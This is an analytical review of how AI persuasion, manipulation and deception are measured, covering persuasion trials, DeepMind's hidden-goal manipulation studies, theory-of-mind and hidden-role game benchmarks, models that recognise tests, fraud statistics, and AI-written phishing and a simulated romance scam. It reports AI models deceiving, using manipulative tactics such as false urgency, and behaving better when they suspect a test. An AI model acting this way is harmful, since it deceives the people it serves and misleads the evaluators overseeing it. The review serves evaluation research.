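In the *Science* study, the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model with web search check 466,769 claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Overall, it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer GPT-4o was also 12.5 points less accurate than the older one.

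The researchers then picked the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. They contained 22.1 claims each, compared with an average of 5.6, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, it became no more persuasive. That test was weak, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But in the broader data, too, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that keeps adding claims may run out of reliable ones.

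A model can be persuasive and still be accurate. Training the open models on successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points without making them less persuasive. In the expert trials, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

### Studies that found larger gains from personalisation

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026) describes a "consensus" that personalisation is decisive. It bases this on the claim that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2%, but the original experiment didn't find that.

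*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people had short debates with either GPT-4 or another person, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher with a GPT-4 that had these facts than with a human who did not. That difference combines the effect of personalisation with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a human. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than the humans', though this could be chance. The gain from personalisation alone is therefore 1.812 / 1.219 = 1.49, or 49% higher odds.

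That is still a substantial gain, but it comes from only 150 debates in each GPT-4 condition and is barely statistically significant (P = 0.04). One of the researchers told PsyPost that GPT-4's advantage came from its choice of arguments (*Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*). It presented a universal basic income to Republicans as good for economic growth and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality. Humans who received the same facts about their opponents did no better than those who didn't.

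In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's models write adverts and political appeals for people with particular traits. More extraverted participants, for example, preferred an iPhone advert written for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". But participants mostly rated how persuasive the messages were, which doesn't show whether the messages persuaded them. In a stricter test where each person saw only one version, messages matched to the person's traits got higher ratings but had no detectable effect on how much people said they would pay for the phone or donate to a politician.

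Most of these tests also compared a message matched to the recipient with one written for a different kind of person. This exaggerates the benefit of personalisation if a mismatched message persuades less well than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two experiments on donation appeals. Messages personalised for the wrong person did worse than generic ones in both experiments, while correctly personalised messages beat generic ones in only one.

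### Why the results disagree

Salvi's team found a larger gain than the *Science* study, and the amount of information about the listener can't easily explain the difference. In an earlier experiment, Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from tailoring messages to demographic facts. They argued in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) that other methods or better models might do more. The *Science* study then gave models much more than demographic facts, including the person's own reasons for their view, but tailoring still added less than a point.

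The length of the model's replies may matter more. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to be selective about its arguments. In the *Science* study, models could make 25 claims, so they may often have included the argument that suited the listener anyway. This explanation would reconcile the two results, but I know of no experiment that tests it directly.

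Topic may matter too. The gain for personalised GPT-4 was smaller on questions where people held strong opinions, though the estimate was too uncertain to show a real difference. Tailoring can also fail when people have no prior opinion. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, 2026) tested 407 people on a fictional scenario they had no views about. Framing the advice around a person's interests and using a warm tone each made it less persuasive when used alone, but the two together did better than their separate effects would suggest.

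Most of these studies involved a single message or conversation, and a model might learn to use personal information better over time. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Tailored to you* (2026) with 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot used a survey about the person, another remembered earlier conversations, and a third did neither. After the first day, people were less willing to take advice from the two personalised versions than from the third. The gap then narrowed, most clearly for the survey version. But the memory version had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off. Five days is also short compared with the months or years people may use one assistant.

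Models can use information about a listener when success depends on it. In the policy game by Moore and colleagues, o3 persuaded a computer program only 6% of the time when o3 had to find out what the program knew and valued. When the researchers gave o3 that information, it succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 22% for humans. When people played the program's role, giving o3 the information made no significant difference. Such information therefore helps most when the listener responds only to the right facts, and most people are easier to persuade than that.

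### When people argue back less

Some of AI's persuasive advantage may come from how people treat it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a person. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI had no real opinions or had fixed ones, so they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

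The same kind of AI wrote the replies in both groups, so this difference reflects the audience's beliefs rather than the model's skill. It could shrink if people came to see chatbots as open to argument, even if the models didn't change.

Tech Policy Press's *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, however, found little evidence that persuasion depended on people knowing the source was AI. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that conversations with AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised it as AI. People may argue less with an AI about exercise than about beliefs they care about. Knowing the source is AI also can't easily explain the results of the expert trials, where nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

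### A test that would change the reading

If the persuasive gain from personalisation rose over time while the amount of information stayed constant, that would be much stronger evidence that AI systems can model people than a rise in their persuasion scores.

A good test would give the same model a correct profile of the listener, somebody else's profile or no profile, and keep the number of claims and words equal across the three groups. Comparing the correct profile with the wrong one would show whether the personal facts mattered, or only the instruction to personalise. If the advantage of a correct profile over no profile rose from half a point to 3 or 4 points over a few model generations, the number of claims couldn't explain the increase.

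Such a test needs surprisingly few people if the gain is large. With the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number required is roughly

people per group = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / gain)²

If individual changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, a study needs about 34,000 people per group to detect a gain of 0.43 points, but only about 700 per group to detect a gain of 3 points.

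Nobody appears to run this test regularly. Only one study in Hölbling and colleagues' review explicitly used personalisation. The *Science* study measured its effect in all three experiments, but these took place within six months and used different methods and models, so they don't show a trend. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) retested the instruction to use facts on four newer models. This is a step towards regularly testing the effect of how much information a model supplies, but not of how well it understands the listener.

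## Manipulation and deception evaluations

Persuasion trials measure every change of mind, whether the persuader gave good reasons or frightened the listener. Safety researchers worry most about manipulation, which means deliberately bypassing a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that works by causing false beliefs.

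### False statements, attempts and success

News reports of growing "AI deception" often mix three measurements: how often a model says false things, how often it tries to manipulate someone, and how often people are deceived. A chatbot that invents a court case, for example, may not be trying to influence anyone. But if a chatbot pretends an offer ends tonight, it is trying to manipulate the customer, even if the customer ignores the claim.

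A persuader can also mislead people without saying anything false. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 1,100 simulated rounds of Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors try to avoid discovery. The AI impostors mostly gave vague or evasive answers instead of lying outright, so a count of false statements would have missed most of their deception. Counting their attempts to deceive would have exaggerated their success, because the deception gave them no consistent advantage.

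Only the number of people a model succeeds in manipulating or deceiving measures its power over human psychology, and that number can stay flat even as the model tries more often. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency to deceive in certain limited circumstances. But a trial with 610 people found no significant difference in how well the two models changed beliefs or behaviour. The trial could easily have missed a modest improvement, though. If the 421 participants who talked to a chatbot were split evenly between the models, a gap of less than about 10 percentage points wouldn't have been statistically significant.

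### DeepMind's nine studies

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes much larger tests of Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants. The nine studies covered public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the subject.

About a third of the participants had no contact with AI and read cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to a version of Gemini that had a hidden goal, such as promoting a risky investment, and instructions not to deceive anyone, which the researchers call non-explicit steering. Under explicit steering, Gemini also had a hidden goal but was instructed to use specific manipulative tactics.

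In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects. They could then give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. The researchers had invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups, and told participants so afterwards.

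The table shows the share of people initially leaning the other way who changed sides. For people who were neutral or already agreed, it shows the share who moved at least halfway from their first rating to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
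| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini changed beliefs most in finance, where both versions clearly beat the cards. In health, the explicitly steered version got more people to change sides, but the other version was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. Effects on behaviour were smaller. Gemini made people more likely to sign a petition and to stake their bonus, but it had no detectable effect on donations or on either action measured in health.

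These figures measure efficacy, or how well the model influences people when it tries. They include people whom Gemini convinced with sound arguments. The difference between the two AI versions better shows what manipulation added. On policy topics, that difference was too small to distinguish from chance. On health topics, explicit steering raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%. But people also found the explicitly steered version more knowledgeable and engaging on health, so the increase may have come from better conversation rather than manipulation.

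Akbulut and colleagues also measured propensity, or how often the model tries to manipulate. An AI judge checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Explicit steering therefore more than tripled the rate of attempted manipulation but barely increased Gemini's success.

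Gemini's appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired. People were less likely to move towards its position in conversations where it made these appeals, and more likely to do so where it disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting.

Propensity scores also depend on the judge. DeepMind's judge labeled about 95% of clear-cut examples correctly but matched human labels on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set.

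### Why a single manipulation index would mislead

In a summary of the studies for DeepMind, King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, concludes that success in one domain does not predict success in another. A single index would hide such differences. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome after talking to Gemini with the odds after reading the cards. For strengthened views under explicit steering in finance, the calculation is

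(316 strengthened / 328 not) / (99 strengthened / 489 not) = 4.76

The equivalent figures are 1.46 for policy and 1.04 for health, where 1 means no difference. The geometric mean of the finance, policy and health figures, a standard way to average ratios, is 1.93, which is far too low for finance and too high for health. If the developer added a second finance study with the same result, the index would rise to 2.42 without any change in the model.

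The index would also depend on how effective the cards were. They strengthened the views of 17% of people in finance and 58% in health, perhaps because the health cards looked like customer reviews. Explicitly steered Gemini strengthened more people's views in health (59%) than in finance (49%), but its odds ratio was lower in health because the cards were so effective there.

Results from one country may not apply in another. Indian participants were more willing than British and American ones to take the actions offered in policy and health, although their views strengthened less often. But this comparison includes people who saw only the cards, so the difference may partly reflect a greater general willingness to sign, donate or buy.

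Because the studies tested only one model, they can't show whether improvement in one domain usually comes with improvement in the others. If it does, an index could still detect progress, though it would be a poor guide to any particular use. Repeating the nine studies with several generations of models would answer this, and DeepMind has published the materials for doing so.

### Theory-of-mind benchmarks

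Many deceptions require keeping track of what the victim believes. Theory-of-mind benchmarks test this skill, usually with stories like the Sally-Anne test, in which someone moves Sally's marble while she is away and the test taker must say where she will look for it. Leading models answer the classic versions almost perfectly, so researchers alter the stories to see whether the models still answer correctly.

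*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early test by the psychologist Tomer Ullman. In the original story, a bag is full of popcorn but is labelled "chocolate", so someone who reads the label will expect chocolate. In 2023 Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that the person would now know it contained popcorn.

Newer models handle more of these changes, but not all. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested models on 14 new questions based on Ullman's changes. On ten of them, Claude got full marks when it could reason before answering and 70% when it couldn't. Every model scored zero on two of the other four. On the last two, GPT-5 got half marks and the other models scored zero. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude called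 this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers marked this wrong, presumably because Adu would see the flower on the suitcase when he came back.

Scores on theory-of-mind tests can fall sharply when researchers search for the hardest stories. In a study by Melanie Sclar and colleagues that did this, GPT-4o got 9% of the questions right and Llama 3.1 70B got none right (cited in Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*). Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

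Sahin and colleagues also studied how models solve the standard stories. In Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, they found components that responded when a character's belief no longer matched reality. Largely the same components responded to an out-of-date photograph and to a copied variable in code that kept its old value. When they inserted the signal from the photograph task into belief stories, it shifted the model's answers as much as the signal from other belief stories did. So the benchmark partly tests a general ability to track outdated information. That ability may well help a model predict people, but a rising score isn't specific evidence that the model understands minds.

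General progress in AI should therefore raise these scores too. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a comparison of 41 open models in which the larger ones were more sensitive to what a character knew.

Answering questions about beliefs is also different from causing beliefs. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could make characters believe particular things by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. For example, a model could give Olivia a false belief about where a clock is by letting her see it in the cupboard, sending her out and then moving it. For each task, the models also read a story and were asked what its characters believed. The table gives the results for tasks that involved a false belief.

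| Model | Answered all questions correctly | Produced the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Of the four models, GPT-5 scored lowest on questions and by far the highest on actions. It was the only model to outperform the human participants, although its success varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a military base. A question-and-answer benchmark would therefore have ranked the strongest planner last. However, the characters went wherever the model sent them, and real people are less likely to comply.

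### Games of hidden roles and hidden values

In games of hidden roles, some players must deceive others who are trying not to be fooled. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) studied Mafia, in which two secret mafia members try to survive while the others vote on whom to eliminate. GPT-4o played every role in 35 games. An AI judge then read the transcripts and tried to identify the mafia. It named at least one member correctly 52% of the time, compared with 59% for transcripts of 28 games between people.

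Kao and colleagues conclude that the AI players deceived more effectively, but their evidence is weak. The 7-point gap could easily be due to chance, even if every transcript excerpt counted as an independent observation. The AI games also contained about 70 times as many words, which may have affected the judge, and GPT-4o never had to deceive a person.

Live games against people would be much better evidence. Kao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people and AI agents played together, but players had to speak in turn, which may have favoured the AI.

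The evaluation closest to a negotiation with real people is the policy game by Moore and colleagues. In this game, o3 struggled to persuade a computer program unless o3 could see the program's information and preferences. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) reports the same weakness in an earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview.

Moore and colleagues also ran a version in which human targets used their own values instead of assigned ones. When the persuaders had to discover those values, o3 succeeded 43% of the time and people 37%, a gap that could be due to chance. When the persuaders were told the values, o3 succeeded 94% of the time and people 54%. This lead was statistically significant, although o3's rate comes from only 18 games.

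People could be persuaded in these games without being fooled. In the version with assigned values, Moore and colleagues compared people's choices with those the program would have made from the same information. Judged by the assigned values, people's choices were virtually never worse than the program's and were better in 19% of games. Some proposals suited both sides, so a persuader could win without harming the target.

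### Tests with simulated victims

A simulated victim can respond very differently from a real one. In the same games, o3's messages persuaded 51% of people when the model had to discover their assigned values, but Moore and colleagues calculated that those messages would have persuaded the simulated victim in only 2% of games. A developer who had tested o3 only on the simulated victim would have concluded that the model was a poor persuader.

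Using simulated people can also change how the persuader behaves. When a language model played the human participant in DeepMind's policy conversations, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering. Both rates were more than double those with real people.

OpenAI's former MakeMePay and MakeMeSay tests used another AI model as the victim, so their scores measure influence over that particular model and may not reflect influence over people. Training to be helpful might make the victim model comply when a person would be suspicious, and safety training might make it refuse when a person would go along.

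Trends in scores are hard to interpret too. If the developer replaces the simulated victim with a newer, more cautious model, scores can fall even though the persuader has improved. If the victim stays the same, new persuaders may score higher by exploiting its quirks. Simulated victims are still useful for cheap early checks and for tests that would be unethical with people, but a developer should regularly compare them with human participants, for example in controlled scam experiments.

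### When models recognise a test

Recent models often recognise that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its measured propensity to manipulate or deceive can fall without any change in how it treats ordinary users.

Suppose a model manipulates people in 20% of conversations it classifies as real and 5% of those it classifies as tests (the figures are invented). If it recognises 10% of tests, its measured rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 5% = 18.5%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%. That is less than half the earlier rate, even though the successor manipulates real users just as often.

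Efficacy scores can be too low because a model that suspects it is being tested may not try its hardest to persuade. Slater and colleagues saw no sign of this in their experiment but warn that the risk is greater when a test is unrealistic. Developers could check whether models behave differently in tests by comparing test results with anonymised records of ordinary conversations. If manipulation became rarer in tests but not in those records, the apparent improvement would probably come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

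## Fraud statistics and controlled scam experiments

Laboratory tests of manipulation use small stakes, and models may detect that they are being tested. Real scammers take people's savings, and governments and banks add up the losses every year, but these totals depend on much more than how persuasive the scammers are.

### Three ways for losses to grow

Fraud losses are the product of three numbers:

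losses = people contacted × conversion rate × loss per victim

The conversion rate, the share of people contacted who do what the scammer asks, is the only one of the three that directly measures influence over people. The number contacted depends mostly on how cheaply criminals can send messages. Loss per victim depends a little on persuasion, since a scammer may talk someone into a second payment, but also on how much money the victim has and how quickly a bank steps in.

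Here is an invented case in which AI makes messages cheaper but slightly less convincing:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 10 million | 25 million |
| Conversion rate | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Victims | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Loss per victim | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total losses | $20 million | $40 million |

Fraud losses can rise even when scam messages become less persuasive. If scammers send 2.5 times as many messages and each is a fifth less likely to work, the number of victims doubles, and so do losses if the average loss per victim stays the same. Losses can also stay flat while messages become more persuasive, for example if the messages that reach people are twice as likely to work but spam filters start blocking half of all messages sent.

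### The FBI's figures for 2025

The best-known American figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from the public. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. Losses were 26% higher than in 2024. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives 859,532 complaints for 2024, which makes it possible to split the increase:

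1.258 (losses) = 1.173 (complaints) × 1.072 (loss per complaint)

So most of the rise came from extra complaints. Complaints could have risen because scammers contacted more people, because they deceived a larger share of them, or because more victims reported the crime. The FBI has no count of the people scammers contacted, so it can't separate these causes. A 26% rise is about as likely if AI has only made scams cheaper to run as if it has made them more convincing, so it is little evidence for or against the tractability hypothesis.

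In investment fraud, the most costly category, complaints rose by 52% and losses rose by 32%, so the average loss per complaint fell from about $137,000 to about $118,500.

Complaints about phishing (messages that pose as a legitimate organisation to get money, passwords or personal details) fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, but losses rose from $18.7 million to $215.8 million. The average loss per complaint rose from $63 to $1,127. Because the 2023 average was so low, most people who complained that year had probably lost nothing, so the increase might mean that far more recipients now fall for the messages.

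However, the mix of people filing complaints also changed. People who gave their age as 60 or over filed under 1% of phishing complaints in 2023 and 25% in 2025. Older people probably didn't become that much more exposed to phishing in two years. A change in who reports, or in how the centre records complaints, seems more likely. It could also explain much of the rise in average losses.

### How a complaint gets an AI tag

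The FBI's 2025 report is the first with a section on AI. The FBI tagged 22,364 complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893 million, or 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of those losses. Business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as an executive or supplier to divert a payment, accounted for $30 million, and romance scams for $19 million.

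The FBI applies its AI tag when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". It did not record the tag in 2023 or 2024, so there is not yet enough data to identify a trend.

This definition can include scams that didn't use AI and miss scams that did. A complaint about a fake fund that promised profits from AI trading would presumably get the tag, even if people had written every message. A victim who chatted with a language model for months without suspecting it would have no reason to mention AI.

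The FBI thinks many victims don't realise how far AI is involved. It points out that investment fraud losses exceeded $8 billion, while AI-tagged complaints accounted for only $632 million of that. But the gap could also mean that most investment scammers made little use of AI. An FBI programme called Operation Level Up offers better evidence. In 2025 it contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them didn't know they were being scammed. Those victims probably wouldn't have noticed if AI was used to write the messages.

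The tagged total will probably rise in the 2026 report even if the scams are no more convincing than before, because publicity about AI scams encourages victims to mention AI.

### Under-reporting and the $148 billion estimate

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, put investment-scam losses at $7.9 billion in 2025, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. The FBI's figure was $8.6 billion. It's reassuring that the two are close, but neither is much of an independent check on the other, because both depend on who chooses to report and some victims may have reported to both.

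A much larger number comes from the Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), published in July. It estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion in 2025, up 25.8% from 2024. The federation got this by multiplying the FBI's total by 7.1 to allow for unreported crime:

$20.877 billion × 7.1 = $148.2 billion

The multiplier comes from a US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimate that victims report about 14% of such crimes (1 / 0.14 ≈ 7.1). The Consumer Federation of America used the same method for both years, so its estimate rose by the same percentage as the FBI's figure and is not independent evidence of growth.

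The federation also says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", which is the FBI's $893 million multiplied by 7.1. But the AI tag marks complaints already counted in the FBI's total, so the $148.2 billion includes the $6.3 billion.

A fixed multiplier may be reasonable for estimating the scale of fraud losses, though the estimate will be too high if people who lose large sums are more likely to report them. It is less suitable for measuring change over time. If the share of losses that victims report had risen from 14% to 17.6%, the FBI's total would have grown by 26% with no increase in fraud.

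### British figures: new definitions and better blocking

British figures come mainly from banks and card companies, so they depend less on whether victims contact the police. Members of UK Finance, an industry body, report the value of losses and the number of cases, according to its *Annual Fraud Report 2026*. They also separate unauthorised fraud, such as the use of a stolen card, from authorised push payment fraud, which is much more relevant to persuasion because criminals trick people into sending the money themselves.

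Payment Expert (2026) reports that in 2025 unauthorised losses fell by 5% to £703.4 million, while authorised losses rose by 19% to £576.4 million. Computer Weekly reports that the number of authorised cases rose by only 7%, to more than 280,000. The average loss per authorised case therefore grew by about 11% (1.19 / 1.07 = 1.11).

The reported 7% increase in authorised fraud cases to 280,000 in 2025 implies that there were about 262,000 cases in 2024, but older reports give a much lower figure for that year. Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023* gives 232,429 cases for 2023, and Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reports a 20% fall in 2024, which leaves about 186,000. Measured from that figure, the increase to 280,000 would be 51%. UK Finance must have revised the 2024 figure upwards or started counting cases that it used to leave out. This added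 about 76,000 cases to the 2024 figure, far more than the reported increase of about 18,000 between 2024 and 2025.

Better blocking also means that losses can fall while attempted fraud rises. TechRound reports that banks stopped £1.45 billion of fraud in 2024, or 67p of every pound criminals tried to steal, and £1.68 billion in 2025, or 70p of every pound. These figures imply that attempted fraud rose by 11%, from about £2.16 billion (1.45 / 0.67) to £2.40 billion (1.68 / 0.70). The 70p figure matches the published losses only if it excludes authorised payments, so it covers unauthorised fraud, where losses fell by 5% even though attempts rose.

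Government policy also affects the figures. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending money. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that an independent review, published in July, found that the Payment Systems Regulator's policies had reduced losses in their first year. UK Finance's figures, however, show losses from such scams rising by 19% in 2025. Both can be right because they cover different payments and periods, and the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) warns that comparisons between its data and UK Finance's are only indicative. Reimbursement presumably also makes victims more likely to tell their bank, which would raise the number of reported cases even if scammers were no more successful.

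### Phishing experiments

Researchers can measure conversion directly by sending people harmless imitations of scam emails and counting how many click. They know exactly how many people they contacted, and they can compare different kinds of messages by randomly assigning who receives each one.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier et al., 2023) compared emails written by GPT-4 with emails that people wrote using an established method for making phishing credible. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen et al., 2024) repeated the comparison with newer models and individually tailored messages (spear phishing). *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) reports on a much larger test conducted as part of a university's security training.

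| Experiment | People | Generic email | AI email | Human email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | about 7,700 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

Heiding's team concluded from the first two experiments that AI had caught up with human experts in a year. The evidence for this is weak. Each group in the 2024 experiment had about 25 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference between AI and experts extends about 28 percentage points either way. The comparison also favoured the AI, which wrote a separate email for each person after searching for public information about them, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. The click rate for the experts' emails was also much lower than in 2023, so changes in the test may explain part of the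 apparent catch-up.

The participants had signed up at universities to receive marketing emails, which probably made them more willing to click than typical targets. But only 60 of the 101 showed any sign of activity after signing up. Some of the rest may never have seen the email, which would make the click rates too low.

The 2026 experiment is much more reliable, and AI did worse than people in it. Messages personalised by hand got 24.2% of recipients to click, compared with 10.0% for AI-personalised ones. The researchers used only open models small enough to run on their own computers and made little effort to optimise them, so they regard 10.0% as a lower bound, and leading models might do considerably better.

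AI had no clear advantage over people at writing generic phishing emails. Czybik and colleagues found that messages AI had personalised with facts about the recipient beat generic ones by a similar margin whether a person or a model had written the generic ones. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), an experiment with about 9,000 university employees, also found that AI-written emails were about as effective as human-written ones.

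That seems to conflict with the persuasion trials, where giving a model information about the listener added less than half a point. The results may differ because personal details serve another purpose in a scam. An email that mentions your current project looks as if it comes from someone who knows you, whatever your personality or values.

Czybik and colleagues also found that people with a low or medium amount of public information about them clicked most. If the models had succeeded by understanding each person, more information should have led to more clicks. But people with large public profiles may simply be more used to unsolicited email, so the result isn't conclusive.

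These experiments also show how AI could increase losses even if it is worse than people at deception. In the 2026 study, each AI-personalised email cost about $0.03, or $0.30 per click. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research and write one personalised email by hand. At a click rate of 24.2%, that would be 2 hours and 20 minutes of work per click. Criminals who switched to AI could get less than half the click rate and still reach far more victims.

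### A simulated romance scam

The most expensive scams build trust over weeks. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance-baiting, in which scammers befriend someone online and then steer them into a fake investment. In the experiment, 22 people texted with two partners for seven days, believing both were human. One partner was an AI system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the other was a person whom the researchers had trained for six hours. All the conversations were platonic.

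On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partners with 18%. Participants also reported significantly more trust in the AI (p = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One said the AI made them feel "heard and understood".

The trust result is stronger than the compliance result. About ten people complied with the AI and four with a human. Because every participant had both partners, the statistical significance of that gap depends on how many people complied with both. By a standard exact test, it would be significant only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The apps also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity tool, which some people may simply have preferred.

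The experiment also left out the stage at which most targets of a real scam stop replying. Participants had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the 46% figure does not estimate the share of people contacted by a scammer who would comply. The human partners were university staff, not experienced scammers, and installing an app is a much smaller request than handing over savings. Still, an AI system that people trust more than a trained human after a week is closer to what the tractability hypothesis predicts than a well-written email is. A similar result from a larger experiment that used the same app for both partners would be quite strong evidence for the hypothesis.

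Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, many of whom had been trafficked. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for AI models, and that bosses kept the final stage, when the victim hands over money, for their most skilled staff.

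Fraud losses may therefore lag well behind what AI can do. They could also rise sharply without AI becoming more persuasive, if models became cheaper than forced labour or if police raids made large workforces too risky.

### Why security companies' trends are weaker evidence

Companies that sell scam protection publish their own figures, often sooner than governments do. They have a commercial interest in alarming numbers, but a bigger problem is that they count what their own products detect among their own customers, so the total can rise just because a company gained customers or improved its detector. Counts of "AI-written" scams also depend on software that guesses whether AI wrote a message, and few outsiders can check those guesses.

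Czybik and colleagues cite a figure from the security firm Barracuda Networks that attributes 66% of data breaches to spear phishing, which makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails. If this is accurate, a spear-phishing email is at least 1,900 times as likely to cause a breach as an ordinary phishing email. In the university experiment, people clicked on hand-personalised emails about six times as often as on generic ones. Criminals may save personalised emails for people with access to valuable systems, which would explain part of the difference. In that case, the Barracuda figure mostly reflects whom criminals target and is weak evidence of how persuasive the emails are.

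Company data would be more useful if companies reported how many messages reached people and how many recipients responded, using the same definitions and a stable group of customers each year.

### The number that would give early warning

The most useful number to publish would be the share of contacted people who pay, for each type of scam. None of the major fraud reports includes it, mainly because different companies hold the data needed to calculate it. Computer Weekly reports that 66% of Britain's authorised payment fraud began on social media. The platforms can see how many people a scam account messaged and how many replied, while the banks know who paid. A regulator could ask both for totals and divide the number who paid by the number contacted, without publishing anything about individual victims.

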